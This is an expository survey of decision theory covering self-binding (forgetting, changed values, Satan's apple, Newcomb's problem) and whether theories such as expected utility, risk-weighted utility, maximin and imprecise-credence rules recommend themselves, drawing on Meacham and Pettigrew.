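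The grower who will hear a forecast before planting has no reason to bind herself, because the plan she would fix in advance, rice if the forecast is wet and wheat if it is dry, is the one she will follow anyway. If the only available device bound her to wheat whatever the forecast, she would want at least 8.8 − 7.2 = 1.6 units in compensation to accept it.

### Forgetting, changed values and weak will

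The price measures how much an agent wants to bind her future self, but it doesn't identify what is at fault. Meacham describes three agents whose decision theory is not at fault. He uses them to explain why a theory need not always recommend itself, but all three also want to bind their future selves.

The first agent knows that a coin landed heads, and knows that she will forget this before she can bet on it. Suppose the bet pays $10 on heads and costs $12 on tails. She now values the bet at $10. Once she has forgotten, she will give heads a credence of ½, value the bet at −$1 and turn it down. She would therefore pay up to $10 now to bind herself to accept. Turning down the bet will be the right choice given her later credences, but she will no longer know that the coin landed heads.

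In another case, the agent cares only about the happiness of sentient beings but believes she will one day care only about money. By her present standards, a life spent promoting happiness is much better than the life she expects to lead. She will follow the same decision theory throughout, so she wants to bind her future self because she expects her utilities to change.

An agent who foresees a change in her values need not want to prevent it. Verbeek imagines Mark, an 11-year-old who finds girls repellent but has seen slightly older boys change, and so expects to seek out girls' company in a few years. Verbeek thinks Mark has no reason to commit himself now to avoiding them. Unlike the office worker, who distrusts the judgment he will make outside the bar, Mark can expect a real change in what is good for him. Whether Mark would pay to bind himself depends on what his present preference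 is about. If he wants his older self to do whatever that self will enjoy, binding is worth nothing to him. If he wants his older self to avoid girls whatever that self enjoys, he would pay for binding, though perhaps foolishly.

Meacham's remaining agent is an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere at the local bar but believes she will start drinking if she goes. She would most prefer to go and not drink, but she does not expect to manage that, so EDT recommends staying at home. She would pay for a device that kept her sober at the bar, up to the difference in value between a sober evening there and an evening at home. If she went without the device and drank, she would be departing from her decision theory, so it would be hard to fault the theory. Verbeek likewise distinguishes weakness of will, usually understood as a lapse in rationality, from a foreseen change of preference, after which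 a person who gives in may be perfectly rational.

In a story from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, quoted in *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989), a nineteenth-century Russian takes elaborate precautions in case his values change. He is a young nobleman who will inherit vast estates in several years. As a socialist, he intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that, if he loses them, she should regard the man who asks as someone else. In middle age he asks her to consent, and she refuses.

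Parfit approves of her refusal because she made her promise to the young man, only he could release her from it, and in the relevant sense he no longer exists. Beck replies that Parfit also holds that nobody can bind another person by a promise. If the middle-aged man is too different from the young one to release the wife, then the young man had no right to sign away his inheritance. Beck adds that the years have probably changed the wife too, which weakens her obligation. And if the husband's change is like a death, she is now his widow and no longer the wife whose consent the document requires.

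Whatever the answer, the nobleman has a reason to bind his future self as long as he now wants the peasants to have the land and expects to want otherwise later. The older man would pay to undo the arrangement for the same kind of reason, and each may be maximizing expected utility by his own values. Decision theory explains both preferences, but it does not settle which of them should control the estate.

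### Satan's Apple

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe an agent who wants to bind herself although nothing is wrong with her memory, values or will. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. In Meacham's version, the first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on, and eating a piece is worth its size. Satan makes the offers faster and faster, so that he has made all of them after two minutes. If Eve accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from the Garden of Eden, a loss of 10 units. If she accepts only finitely many, there is no penalty.

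Suppose Eve is certain that her choice about one piece has no bearing on her choices about the others. Whatever she does with the first piece, she will stay in the Garden if she accepts finitely many of the others and lose it if she accepts infinitely many. Accepting the first piece gains her ½ in either case, so she accepts. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, so she eats the whole apple, worth 1, and incurs the penalty of 10. She can foresee that she will end at −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing everything or almost 1 by stopping after a hundred pieces.

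The earlier proof that choosing well at each point yields the best plan does not apply to Eve, because for longer trees it works backwards from the last choices, and she has no last choice. She also never changes her mind about which plans are better. She always prefers stopping after a million and one pieces to stopping after a million, and prefers either to taking them all. Because no plan is best, she has no best plan to abandon.

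If Eve could bind herself to take exactly the first n pieces, she would get 1 − (½)ⁿ. She could get as close to 1 as she liked by choosing a large enough n, so she would gain by binding herself even if she had to give up any amount below 10 units to do it. No choice of n maximizes her expected utility, since a larger n is always slightly better. Meacham handles this by letting the theory permit any act whose expected utility is within some tiny margin of the upper limit.

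Eve's difficulty arises only if her choices do not affect one another. If she believed that taking the first piece would cause her to take all the rest, and that refusing it would cause her to refuse all the rest, she should refuse it. Planning to stop after a million pieces does not link her choices in this way, because she will still do better by taking the next piece when it comes. Arntzenius and colleagues contrast her with Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he never has a reason to abandon a plan to say "1" every time. If he can form that intention and doing so would make him more likely to win, he is irrational not to.

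Binding herself helps Eve only if the binding is extremely reliable. Suppose she binds herself to refuse every further piece but still has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of accepting each one. Over infinitely many offers, she is virtually certain to accept infinitely many pieces.

Arntzenius and colleagues also describe a game in which the trouble arises with only two choices instead of infinitely many. Two lottery tickets, A and B, have unknown values. If either is worth $1, the other is worth $2. If either is worth more than $1, the other is worth twice as much with probability 3/7 and half as much with probability 4/7. A player first learns what A is worth and may pay one cent to receive the value of B minus the value of A. If A is worth $4, the expected value of B is (3/7 × $8) + (4/7 × $2), or about $4.57, so she pays. She then forgets the value of A, learns the value of B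 and can pay one cent for the reverse exchange. She pays again for the same reason. The two exchanges cancel out, and she has lost two cents.

The player's forgetting is not essential, because the same thing happens to two friends who have agreed to share their winnings, each of whom learns the value of one ticket in a separate room and forgets nothing. The example still involves infinity, since the tickets' possible values have no upper limit and each ticket's expected value before the game is infinite.

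### Newcomb's problem at different times

In Newcomb's problem, which has finite prizes and a single choice, a causal decision theorist can want to bind her future self. How much she would pay to bind herself to taking only one box depends on when she gets the chance.

Suppose she can bind herself before the predictor examines her, and the predictor is 99% accurate. Binding herself to take one box would probably cause the predictor to fill it, so her expected payoff would be $990,000. If she leaves the choice open and takes both boxes, her expected payoff is $11,000. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 to bind herself.

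Suppose instead that the chance comes after the prediction. CDT then rates taking both boxes $1,000 higher, however likely the opaque box is to be full, so the price is −$1,000 and she would pay up to $1,000 to avoid being tied to one box. Her preference has changed because she can no longer influence the prediction. She need not have learned anything about the contents, and she values money as she did before. The change happens when she loses that influence, which can be before the prediction is made. If the predictor will announce a forecast tomorrow based on a brain scan from last year, she would already pay today to avoid being tied to one box.

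Meacham considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes the prediction before the agent is born. A causal decision theorist never wants to bind herself in this case, because doing so at any point in her life would be too late to help fill the opaque box. She takes both boxes and probably gets $1,000, even if she has always been able to bind herself to any choice.

A follower of EDT has no demand for binding in the ordinary problem, since she expects to take one box anyway. But Allan Gibbard and William Harper devised a variant in which both boxes are transparent and the agent sees what they hold before she chooses. Once she has seen the contents, her choice is no longer evidence about them, so EDT tells her to take both boxes whatever she sees. Before she looks, she regards binding herself to one box as excellent evidence that it is full, even if the predictor filled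 or left it empty long ago. Given the same accuracy, and a predictor who also foresees whether she will bind herself, the prices for binding to one box are:

| When the chance comes | CDT, either version | EDT, opaque box | EDT, transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | $979,000 | $0 | $979,000 |
| After the prediction, before looking | −$1,000 | $0 | $979,000 |
| After looking | −$1,000 | (no chance to look) | −$1,000 |

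So whether a theory makes an agent want to bind herself in Newcomb's problem depends on when she can do it. Under CDT, she stops wanting to once she can no longer affect the prediction. Under EDT, with transparent boxes, she stops once she learns what they contain. The EDT parallel to a prediction made before the agent's birth is an agent who has always known what her boxes contain. Meacham points out that she would take both boxes even if she could bind herself, but he does not count this as a predictable loss, because she never expected that taking one box would make her richer.

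### The Binding Principle

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve is rational to take every piece. They argue that she suffers because she cannot bind herself, and that this inability is not a defect of rationality. Meacham extracts the Binding Principle from their discussion. According to this principle, if a decision theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, that result does not count against the theory. Arntzenius and colleagues had not stated the principle outright, but they confirmed to Meacham that it was their position.

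The case for the principle starts from the observation that people make decisions one at a time. To the suggestion that each of Eve's choices is rational but the whole sequence is not, Arntzenius and colleagues reply that a norm for whole sequences could not motivate her, because she never chooses a whole sequence.

They also replace Eve with infinitely many advisers, each in a separate cubicle and each concerned only with her good. Adviser 37 decides about piece 37 and knows that he cannot influence the others. If he recommends refusal, Eve loses a piece of apple and is no more likely to stay in the Garden, so he should recommend taking it. So should everyone else, and together they have her expelled. No adviser has made a mistake. If Eve's later choices are as far beyond her present control as the other advisers' choices are beyond his, it is hard to see what mistake she has made. (A follower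 of EDT might disagree about the advisers, since adviser 37 could treat his own refusal as evidence that similar advisers will refuse. This is why Meacham assumes that Eve's choices are not evidence about one another when he applies EDT to her case.)

The principle also affects the dispute between EDT and CDT. Followers of EDT point out that they end up richer than causal decision theorists in Newcomb's problem. One causal reply is that EDT makes its followers poorer in other cases, such as Gibbard and Harper's transparent boxes and Arntzenius's baseball bets. But in both cases, followers of EDT who could bind themselves would do so in time. Before the first announcement, the baseball bettor would pay up to $14 to commit to backing the Yankees in all ten games, since she expects to gain $7 that way and to lose $7 otherwise. By the Binding Principle, neither case then counts against EDT. A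 causal decision theorist whose choice in Newcomb's problem was predicted before her birth can't use the same defence, because binding herself would not have helped her. Arntzenius and colleagues are themselves causal decision theorists, but their defence of Eve takes away one of the best causal replies to EDT's complaint about Newcomb's problem and leaves that complaint unanswered.

Meacham rejects the principle by comparing it with a defence of CDT in Death in Damascus, another case from Gibbard and Harper. A man must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, a very reliable predictor, is waiting in the city where he expects the man to be. As soon as the man decides on one city, he has reason to think he would live longer in the other, so CDT gives him no stable answer. The instability tends to disappear if he can perform a mixed act, such as letting a coin decide. If Death cannot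 predict the coin, the man has a 50% chance of survival.

Meacham finds one possible reply, the Mixed Acts Principle, implausible. It holds that a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who lack mixed acts. But a man with a coin that Death cannot predict is in a different and much better situation than a man without one, so what the first man should do is irrelevant to whether CDT gives good advice to the second. Omniscience is also desirable, but nobody would excuse a theory's bad advice because omniscient agents never receive it. Giving Eve extra binding acts likewise changes her problem, so saying that she would have been fine if she could bind herself only means that she would have been fine in a different situation.

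Meacham accepts a weaker principle, that a bad result does not count against a decision rule if no rule could avoid it without binding. But some rules avoid Eve's result without binding, including his own cohesive decision theory, which recommends the acts she would have bound herself to at the outset.

This is a strong objection to the Binding Principle as a general test. Meacham notes that the principle needs a restriction in any case, since it would otherwise excuse a rule that requires agents to maximize expected utility if they can bind themselves and to minimize it if they cannot. He suggests limiting it to rules that depend only on the agent's credences, utilities and available options. But a rule could meet this restriction and still require agents to maximize expected utility when they have infinitely many options and to minimize it otherwise. Everyone in a binding closure has infinitely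 many options, so the rule would require only agents who cannot bind themselves to minimize expected utility, and the restricted principle would excuse it too.

The objection does less damage to the defence of Eve. The argument about the advisers concerns her actual situation, in which no binding acts are available, and it does not depend on the Binding Principle. A critic still has to say which piece she should have refused, and she would have done better to accept that piece, whatever she went on to do. Meacham can answer that a rule which predictably leads to −9 has a drawback that other rules avoid. He claims no more than that, since he grants that standard decision theory might still be the best theory overall. His own alternative has drawbacks as well. It implies that the alcoholic should go to the bar, because she would have bound herself to go and stay sober, even though she expects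 to drink once she is there.

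## Self-recommendation: whether a theory would choose itself

An agent who wants to bind her future self prefers a different pattern of choices from the one her decision theory will lead her to make. She can compare such patterns more generally by using her current theory to choose among whole decision theories.

In a 1982 passage that Meacham quotes, the philosopher Brian Skyrms called a sequence of decision problems a "world", and the question of which decision theory to adopt for it the "world decision problem". A rule of rational choice that is general enough applies to this problem too. It may recommend itself for some worlds and a conflicting rule for others.

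Meacham defines self-recommendation relative to a perspective, which consists of a credence function and a utility function. A decision rule is self-recommending from a given perspective if the comprehensive strategies that describe what its followers might do are among those with the highest expected utility, as the rule calculates it from that perspective.

A rule can therefore recommend itself given some beliefs and values but not others. Meacham does not expect any rule to recommend itself from every perspective. The bettor who will forget how a coin landed, the woman who will come to care only about money, and the alcoholic outside the bar all rank some other strategy above the one they expect to follow, though their decision theory is not at fault. He therefore considers only agents who believe that they will conditionalize, that their utilities will stay fixed, and that they will almost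 certainly follow their rule.

### Evidential decision theory and the transparent boxes

EDT can fail to recommend itself even to these agents. In the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, a follower of EDT takes both boxes whatever she sees. Meacham compares her with the follower of a rule he calls X-decision theory, who takes one box whatever she sees. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the evidential expected values of the two strategies, before the agent looks, are:

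- one box whatever she sees: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes whatever she sees: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

By EDT's own standard, then, she would do better to follow the other rule. Her choice could also depend on what she sees, which allows two more strategies. If she would take both boxes on seeing the million and one box on not seeing it, she would falsify any prediction, so Meacham does not let such agents play. If she would do the opposite, she would confirm any prediction, and he assumes that a stingy predictor would then leave the box empty, so she would get $1,000.

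CDT fails too, because in Satan's apple Eve can expect far more from a rule that has her stop after a hundred pieces than from CDT. Both theories would pass if Meacham considered only agents who can bind themselves, so someone who accepted the Binding Principle could dismiss both failures. Meacham rejects that principle, so he counts the failures as a reason, though not a conclusive one, to look for another rule.

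### Building the higher-order problem

Meacham calls it "a nice feature" for a rule to recommend itself from a wide variety of perspectives. Pettigrew makes a stronger claim in the draft paper *On choosing how to choose* (2023), that a theory cannot be correct if it fails to recommend itself.

Pettigrew wants to settle disputes in which one side finds the Allais preferences reasonable, the other finds the independence axiom compelling, and neither has any further arguments. He treats a decision theory as an account of how to choose means to one's ends, and so asks how good a means the theory itself is. Philosophers often try to answer this by finding a sequence of choices in which a theory's followers are certain to lose out. Pettigrew objects that a theory may do badly in one situation and make up for it in others. Judging it fairly requires weighing its good results against its bad ones,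 which is itself a task for a decision theory. Using a rival theory would beg the question, so he uses the one being tested.

The problem this creates has the same parts as any other decision problem. In Pettigrew's draft, the options are decision theories, each combined with whatever credences or attitudes to risk it needs. The published successor, *Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek 2025), uses picking strategies instead. A picking strategy s specifies an act s(D) for each decision problem D that the agent might face. It is like one of Meacham's comprehensive strategies, but it covers only those problems.

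The states must settle what each strategy would earn. A state therefore combines a state of the world, ω, with a decision problem D. (The draft adds a third component, which says what the agent would choose if her theory permitted more than one act.) The utility of a strategy is simply the utility of the act it picks:

U(s)(ω, D) = U(s(D))(ω)

Difficult calculations carry no penalty, and the agent cannot make mistakes. Finally, the agent needs a credence p(ω) in each state of the world ω and a credence μ(D) that she will face each problem D. In the basic version, she treats the state and the problem as independent.

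A medical example from Pettigrew's draft can serve as one of the problems. A patient gives credence 0.4 to having one illness and 0.6 to having another, and she can take either of two medicines:

| | Illness 1 | Illness 2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine 1 | 9 | 3 | 5.4 |
| Medicine 2 | 0 | 10 | 6 |

Suppose she does not yet know whether the pharmacy will have Medicine 2 at full strength. She gives credence ½ to its having only a weak version, which is worth 8 instead of 10 against Illness 2 and so has an expected utility of 4.8. She now has four picking strategies:

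| If Medicine 2 is full strength | If Medicine 2 is weak | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| take Medicine 2 | take Medicine 1 | 5.7 |
| take Medicine 1 | take Medicine 1 | 5.4 |
| take Medicine 2 | take Medicine 2 | 5.4 |
| take Medicine 1 | take Medicine 2 | 5.1 |

An expected utility maximizer would take Medicine 2 at full strength and Medicine 1 otherwise. This strategy also has the highest expected utility in advance.

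### Why expected utility theory recommends itself

The example illustrates a theorem about Savage-style expected utility theory, in which the state of the world does not depend on what the agent chooses. For finitely many decision problems, the expected utility of a picking strategy is

EU(s) = Σ_D μ(D) · [ Σ_ω p(ω) · U(s(D))(ω) ]

The bracketed expression is the expected utility of the act that s picks in D. In every problem, an expected utility maximizer picks an act that makes this as large as possible. The weights μ(D) are the same for all strategies, so no other strategy can have a larger total. This proof is the same as the one about the grower and the forecasts, with decision problems in place of pieces of news. If there are infinitely many problems, an integral replaces the outer sum.

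The same formula yields a stronger result. Suppose a strategy picks a suboptimal act in some set of problems, and the agent gives positive probability to facing one of them. Some of the bracketed terms are then smaller and none is larger, so the total is strictly lower. Expected utility theory therefore ranks its own strategies strictly above all others, except those that differ only in how they break ties or in problems the agent is certain not to face.

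The expected utility maximizer does not approve of everyone who maximizes expected utility, however. Pettigrew (2025), in *Choosing from a point of view*, a lecture handout, gives an example about a tennis match. Verity is one-third confident that a player called Paolini will win. She will have the chance to buy a bet that pays £10 if Paolini wins, at a price she does not yet know. Let every price from £0 to £10 be equally likely. If she delegates the decision to an expected utility maximizer whose credence is q, he will buy whenever the price is below 10q. By Verity's lights, his expected profit in pounds is

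(1/10) · ∫₀^{10q} (10/3 − t) dt = (10/3)q − 5q²

This comes to £0.56 if q is 1/3, £0.52 if q is 1/4 and £0.42 if q is 1/2. It is highest when the delegate shares her credence.

### Where the proof needs independence

The proof requires p(ω) to be the same whichever act the agent performs, and μ(D) to be the same whichever strategy she adopts. Pettigrew and colleagues show that the result still holds if the decision problem is evidence about the state of the world, provided that the agent conditionalizes on which problem she faces before she chooses.

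When someone chooses a strategy before the prediction, Newcomb's problem with an opaque box violates the first requirement. The box will probably be full if she adopts one-boxing and empty if she adopts two-boxing, so no single p(ω) applies to both strategies.

With transparent boxes, the second requirement fails. The agent faces one decision problem if she sees a full box and another if she sees an empty one. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either problem, so a follower of EDT maximizes every bracket. But her disposition to take both makes it 99% likely that she will face the problem with the empty box. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, because it assumes that the strategies being compared lead to the same problems with the same probabilities.

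Pettigrew's draft therefore leaves open whether CDT and EDT recommend themselves. The published paper also assumes independence. It mentions a causal decision theorist who would pay, before the prediction, for a pill that turned her into a one-boxer, but sets her aside because her way of choosing would cause her to face a better problem later. The handout raises the worry that every theory for cases where states depend on acts might be self-undermining, but does not resolve it. Meacham's examples show that neither CDT nor EDT recommends itself from every perspective he allows, but neither he nor Pettigrew gives a general account of when these theories do recommend themselves.

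### Risk-weighted expected utility

The rule that squares probabilities, and so gives an agent the Allais preferences, is one version of Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory. Each version uses a risk function R, which can be any continuous, strictly increasing function with R(0) = 0 and R(1) = 1. The squaring rule uses R(p) = p², which makes an agent risk-averse. If R(p) = √p, she gives extra weight to gains she is unsure of and is risk-seeking. If R(p) = p, the theory is the same as ordinary expected utility theory.

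Suppose she can have 1 unit for certain or toss a fair coin for 3 units or nothing. With R(p) = p², the values are:

- the certain unit: 1
- the coin toss: 0 + (½)² × 3 = 0.75

She takes the certain unit, although the coin toss has an expected utility of 1.5.

In a draft paper, Pettigrew asks which version of the theory this agent would choose for a decision she has yet to face. She knows that it will involve two options and two states of the world, with each of the four utilities between 0 and 1. She treats all such problems as equally likely and gives the first state a credence of 0.3. The versions available to her share her credences and use R(p) = pᵏ for various values of k; her own has k = 2. Pettigrew calculates that the agent ranks versions with k between about 1.2 and 2 above her own. She would therefore rather have someone somewhat less risk-averse choose for her, although she does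 not rank expected utility theory (k = 1) above her own rule. A risk-seeking agent with k = 0.5 also prefers less extreme versions to her own, including expected utility theory.

Whether agents who are sensitive to risk want to be less so depends on which decisions they expect. According to the draft, an agent with k = 2 may prefer a version with k = 2.1 if she will have to decide whether to buy a bet at an unknown price.

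Verity's bet shows how this can happen. Give her the risk function R(p) = p². Once she knows the price t, the bet is worth −t + (1/3)² × 10, so she buys it if the price is below £1.11. Now let her compare strategies before she learns the price. Each strategy is to buy whenever the price is below some limit c. The worst possible result is to pay almost c and lose, so her calculation starts at −c. Adding up the weighted steps from there to 0 gives c − c²/15 + c³/675, and the weighted steps from 0 to 10 add c²/90 − c³/1350. The total is

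−c²/18 + c³/1350

The value is negative for every limit above £0 and up to £10. Her own limit of £1.11 is worth about −£0.07, and never buying is worth £0. She would therefore rather hand the decision to someone who refuses every bet.

This is because a win looks much less likely in advance. Once she knows the price, Verity has a 1/3 chance of winning, and squaring reduces its weight to 1/9. Before she knows the price, the chance that it will be low enough for her to buy and that she will win is only 1/27, which squaring reduces to 1/729. Probabilities close to 1 shrink much less in proportion, so she gives the possible losses more weight by comparison.

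### From the Allais preferences to a general result

Pettigrew and colleagues have a shorter argument, built on the structure of Raiffa's urn, that covers every theory allowing the Allais preferences. An agent has 11% credence that she will be offered a choice between £1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of £5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Otherwise, she will receive £1 million without having to choose. She must leave instructions for her stockbroker.

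If she tells the broker to take the certain million, she will receive £1 million. If she tells him to gamble, she gets the risky option from the first Allais choice, with its 1% chance of nothing. So she tells him to take the certain million. But she may well prefer the gamble when she faces the offer herself, as the agent who squares probabilities does once she has drawn a white ball. Her theory then requires her to gamble but forbids her to adopt the strategy of gambling.

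Suppose instead that she prefers the certain million when she faces the offer, and that she receives nothing if the offer does not come. Her instructions now correspond to the second Allais choice, so she tells the broker to gamble. If she is indifferent when she faces the offer, adding £1 to each of the gamble's results makes her strictly prefer to gamble, but so small a sum should not change her preference for the cautious instruction.

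The argument assumes that the theory is structural, meaning that its recommendations depend on the probabilities and utilities of the outcomes, not on what the outcomes are about. A structural theory therefore makes the same recommendation for a choice between instructions as for a choice between lottery tickets with the same probabilities and prizes. Given this assumption, Pettigrew and colleagues can construct a similar case from any violation of the independence axiom.

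They prove that such a theory undermines itself for some credences about future decisions, though not necessarily for all. An agent who is certain which decision she will face has no reason to want a different rule for it. A defender can therefore object that the 11% and the fallback payment were chosen to create the problem. Pettigrew and colleagues reply that one such case may be enough to reveal an inconsistency, as philosophers often say about bets that guarantee a loss. But Pettigrew himself criticized arguments from guaranteed losses on the grounds that one bad situation proves little, so the objection to risk-weighted theory is stronger if the problem is widespread.

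To find out how widespread it is, they consider choices between two acts in two states of the world. They vary the agent's credence in the first state from 0.1 to 0.9, the exponent of her risk function from 0.5 to 2 (excluding 1), and the probability distribution over the utilities. In every combination they check, the agent strictly prefers a strategy that her own risk function does not allow. They have no general theorem about which distributions produce this result.

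### Maximin and the rule that permits everything

Maximin requires an agent to choose an option whose worst possible outcome is best. It uses no credences, so she needs none to apply it to the higher-order problem of choosing a theory. In Pettigrew's draft, all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the agent might face a problem in which every option yields 0 in one of the states. Whichever theory she adopts, her worst outcome is therefore 0, so maximin permits her to adopt any theory, including maximin.

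Maximin would pass even if the agent could rule out such hopeless problems. A strategy's overall worst outcome is the worst it yields in any problem. An agent who follows maximin makes the worst outcome in each problem as good as possible, so no other strategy can have a better overall worst outcome, provided every state of the world is possible in every problem.

Maximin still gives poor advice. Suppose one option yields 0 in the first state and ½ in the second, while another yields 0 and 1. Maximin permits the first option, although the other is never worse and is better in the second state. Pettigrew repairs this with Maximin+, which also forbids any option that another weakly dominates. Maximin+ passes the test too. If another theory weakly dominated it in the higher-order problem, that theory's choice in some particular decision problem would have to weakly dominate the choice made under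 Maximin+, and Maximin+ forbids weakly dominated choices.

A rule that permits every option easily passes the self-recommendation test, since it also permits its own adoption. Pettigrew concludes that failing the test can count against a theory, but that passing it does not show the theory is adequate. He also finds it more impressive when a strict theory passes than when a lenient one does. Expected utility theory forbids many options and still ranks its own strategies first. Maximin is self-recommending only in the sense that it does not rule itself out, and it often does not rule out the alternatives either.

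Pettigrew leaves this out of the abstract for his lecture in the University of Oxford's *John Locke Lectures* (2025), where he says that all the theories he considers, except orthodox expected utility theory, are suboptimal guides by their own standards. The lecture handout is more accurate, because it lists maximin as sometimes self-recommending in a strong sense.

The strong sense matters for theories that permit several options, because two people can follow such a theory and choose differently. In the handout, a theory is strongly self-recommending if it permits every strategy that conforms to it. It is weakly self-undermining if it forbids some of those strategies and strongly self-undermining if it forbids them all. A follower of a weakly self-undermining theory may have to refuse to let some other followers choose for her. If her theory is strongly self-undermining, she has to refuse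 them all.

### Imprecise credences

The difference between weak and strong self-undermining is most important for agents whose evidence does not support exact credences. Many philosophers represent such an agent with a credal set, which contains all the probability functions compatible with her judgments. Three of the rules proposed for her are:

- Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin), which tells her to choose an option whose lowest expected utility, across the functions in the set, is as high as possible
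- E-admissibility, which permits an option if at least one function in the set gives it the highest expected utility
- maximality, which forbids an option only if every function in the set gives a higher expected utility to the same alternative

Pettigrew and colleagues test these rules on a version of a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent thinks it equally likely that she will face either of two choices about the colour of a ball drawn from it:

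| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1: bet on red | £10 | £0 | £0 |
| Choice 1: bet on black | £1 | £11 | £1 |
| Choice 2: bet against red | £0 | £10 | £10 |
| Choice 2: bet against black | £11 | £1 | £11 |

Under Γ-maximin, she bets on red in the first choice, because that bet has an expected value of £3.33 whatever the proportions, whereas the bet on black is worth only £1 if there are no black balls. In the second choice, she bets against red for an expected £6.67, since betting against black might be worth only £4.33. Both times she avoids the bet whose expected value depends on the unknown proportions, as people often do.

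Together, these picks form a strategy that pays £5 on average whatever the colour of the ball. If the ball is red, for example, she gets £10 if she faces the first choice and £0 if she faces the second. Betting on black in the first choice and against black in the second would pay £6 on average, again whatever the colour. This second strategy therefore has a higher expected value under every function in the credal set, so Γ-maximin, when applied to strategies, forbids the only strategy that follows its recommendations for the individual choices.

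Under E-admissibility, she may make either bet in each choice, so all four strategies conform to the theory. Which strategy maximizes expected utility depends on how many black balls one expects:

| Strategy | Best if the expected number of black balls is |
|---|---|
| on red, against black | 21 or fewer |
| on black, against black | between 21 and 39 |
| on black, against red | 39 or more |
| on red, against red | (never) |

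Betting on red in the first choice makes sense if black balls are scarce, and betting against red in the second makes sense if they are plentiful. No single probability function supports both bets, so E-admissibility forbids the combined strategy while permitting the other three. E-admissibility is therefore only weakly self-undermining in this example.

Pettigrew's draft had been harsher, claiming that nearly all the rules for imprecise credences undermine themselves and that their followers would do better, by their own standards, to maximize expected utility with a credence from the middle of their range. The blog post *Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities* (2022) had already argued this for an agent whose credence in one of two states lies between 0.3 and 0.4. Every rule it considered ranked expected utility theory with a credence of 0.35 above itself.

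Both works assigned each theory a single level of performance, even when the theory permitted several options. The blog post assumed the agent would pick among them at random, and the draft gave her fixed credences about which one she would pick. In the urn problem, an agent who picks at random will sometimes bet as though black balls were scarce and sometimes as though they were plentiful. Every function in her credal set ranks picking at random below some consistent strategy.

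The published paper evaluates the conforming strategies one by one and withdraws the verdict for E-admissibility and maximality, which Pettigrew had found to be the most popular of these rules. If the agent treats the state of the world and the decision problem as independent, both rules permit her to choose one function from her credal set and maximize expected utility by it in every problem. However, E-admissibility forbids any randomized strategy that gives every permitted option a positive chance, provided that each function in the set assigns positive probability to problems in which one of those options does not maximize expected utility by that function.

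Maximality is more lenient, because it forbids a strategy only if all the functions agree on a better one. It forbids betting both on red and against red when the two choices are equally likely, since the alternative pays £6 on average instead of £5. If the first choice has only a 10% chance, maximality forbids none of the four strategies. But Pettigrew and colleagues prove that if agents have precise credences about which problem they will face, and are certain that no two options will tie for best whichever probability function one uses, then maximality permits only strategies that maximize expected utility by some function in the set.

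A defender of E-admissibility can accept all this and say that coordination has value under the theory. The coordination requirement applies to strategies and not to single acts, so it does not make the theory inconsistent, though it is odd to require coordination between two choices when the agent will face only one of them. An agent who follows the requirement acts as if she had a precise credence, although she may still regard the options as incomparable. Pettigrew and colleagues leave open how much this differs from the view that she should have precise credences and may choose which ones to have.

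### Can a self-undermining theory be correct?

Pettigrew's argument that it cannot is a reductio:

1. Suppose that a self-undermining theory is correct, so that the options it forbids are exactly the impermissible ones.
2. Because it is self-undermining, it forbids the agent to choose in accordance with it.
3. So it is impermissible for her to choose in accordance with the correct theory of rational choice.
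4. But that can never be impermissible.
5. So the theory is not correct.

The fourth step would be false without some restrictions. For example, the firefighter who has lost his notecard should not recalculate which door is best, even if the calculation would give the right answer. Pettigrew and colleagues therefore assume that using the theory takes no time or other resources, that the agent is able to use it, and that she makes no mistakes. They also limit their claim to cases where her choice of strategy neither affects nor gives evidence about which problems she will face or how good the options in them will be. As stated, then, the argument does not apply to CDT in Newcomb's problem, although others have used similar reasoning there. The argument works best against strongly self-undermining theories. It is weaker against E-admissibility, because a follower of that theory can avoid the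 forbidden strategies and still conform to it.

Even with these restrictions, a defender of risk-weighted theory can resist the fourth step. She can say that the agent should instruct her stockbroker to take the certain million but should gamble if she faces the offer herself. These are different decision problems, and the probability of ending up with nothing is 1% in one and 1/11 in the other. On this view, it can be wrong to adopt a strategy even though each act it would produce is right when the time comes.

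Pettigrew and colleagues regard this as a rational dilemma, because the agent is required to adopt a strategy that picks an impermissible act. They acknowledge that people sometimes have good reason to restrict their own future choices. Ulysses does because the song will change what he wants, and the causal decision theorist who buys the pill does because it will help fill the box. The agent with the stockbroker has neither reason. Her values and her credences about the gamble stay the same, and her instructions do not affect what the broker will be offered. Her reason for wanting him to choose differently comes entirely from her decision theory. This is a real drawback of the theory, and the fourth step amounts to the claim that no correct theory could have it.

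Buchak and others present their theories as fully general. A defender who tried to avoid this problem by limiting the theory to ordinary acts, and excluding the choice of a strategy, would have to give up that generality. Every choice between strategies also has a matching ordinary choice between gambles with the same probabilities and prizes, so the defender would have to explain why the two deserve different answers.

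A risk-weighted theorist could instead let the agent's credences change when she learns which decision she faces, in whatever way makes her then prefer the act that the best strategy prescribes. Some standard arguments for conditionalization assume that rational agents maximize expected utility, so the theorist can reject those arguments. But the agent would then have to become more or less confident that the gamble will pay off merely because someone has offered it to her, even though she regards the offer as irrelevant to the result. Pettigrew and colleagues call this "a significant bullet to bite".

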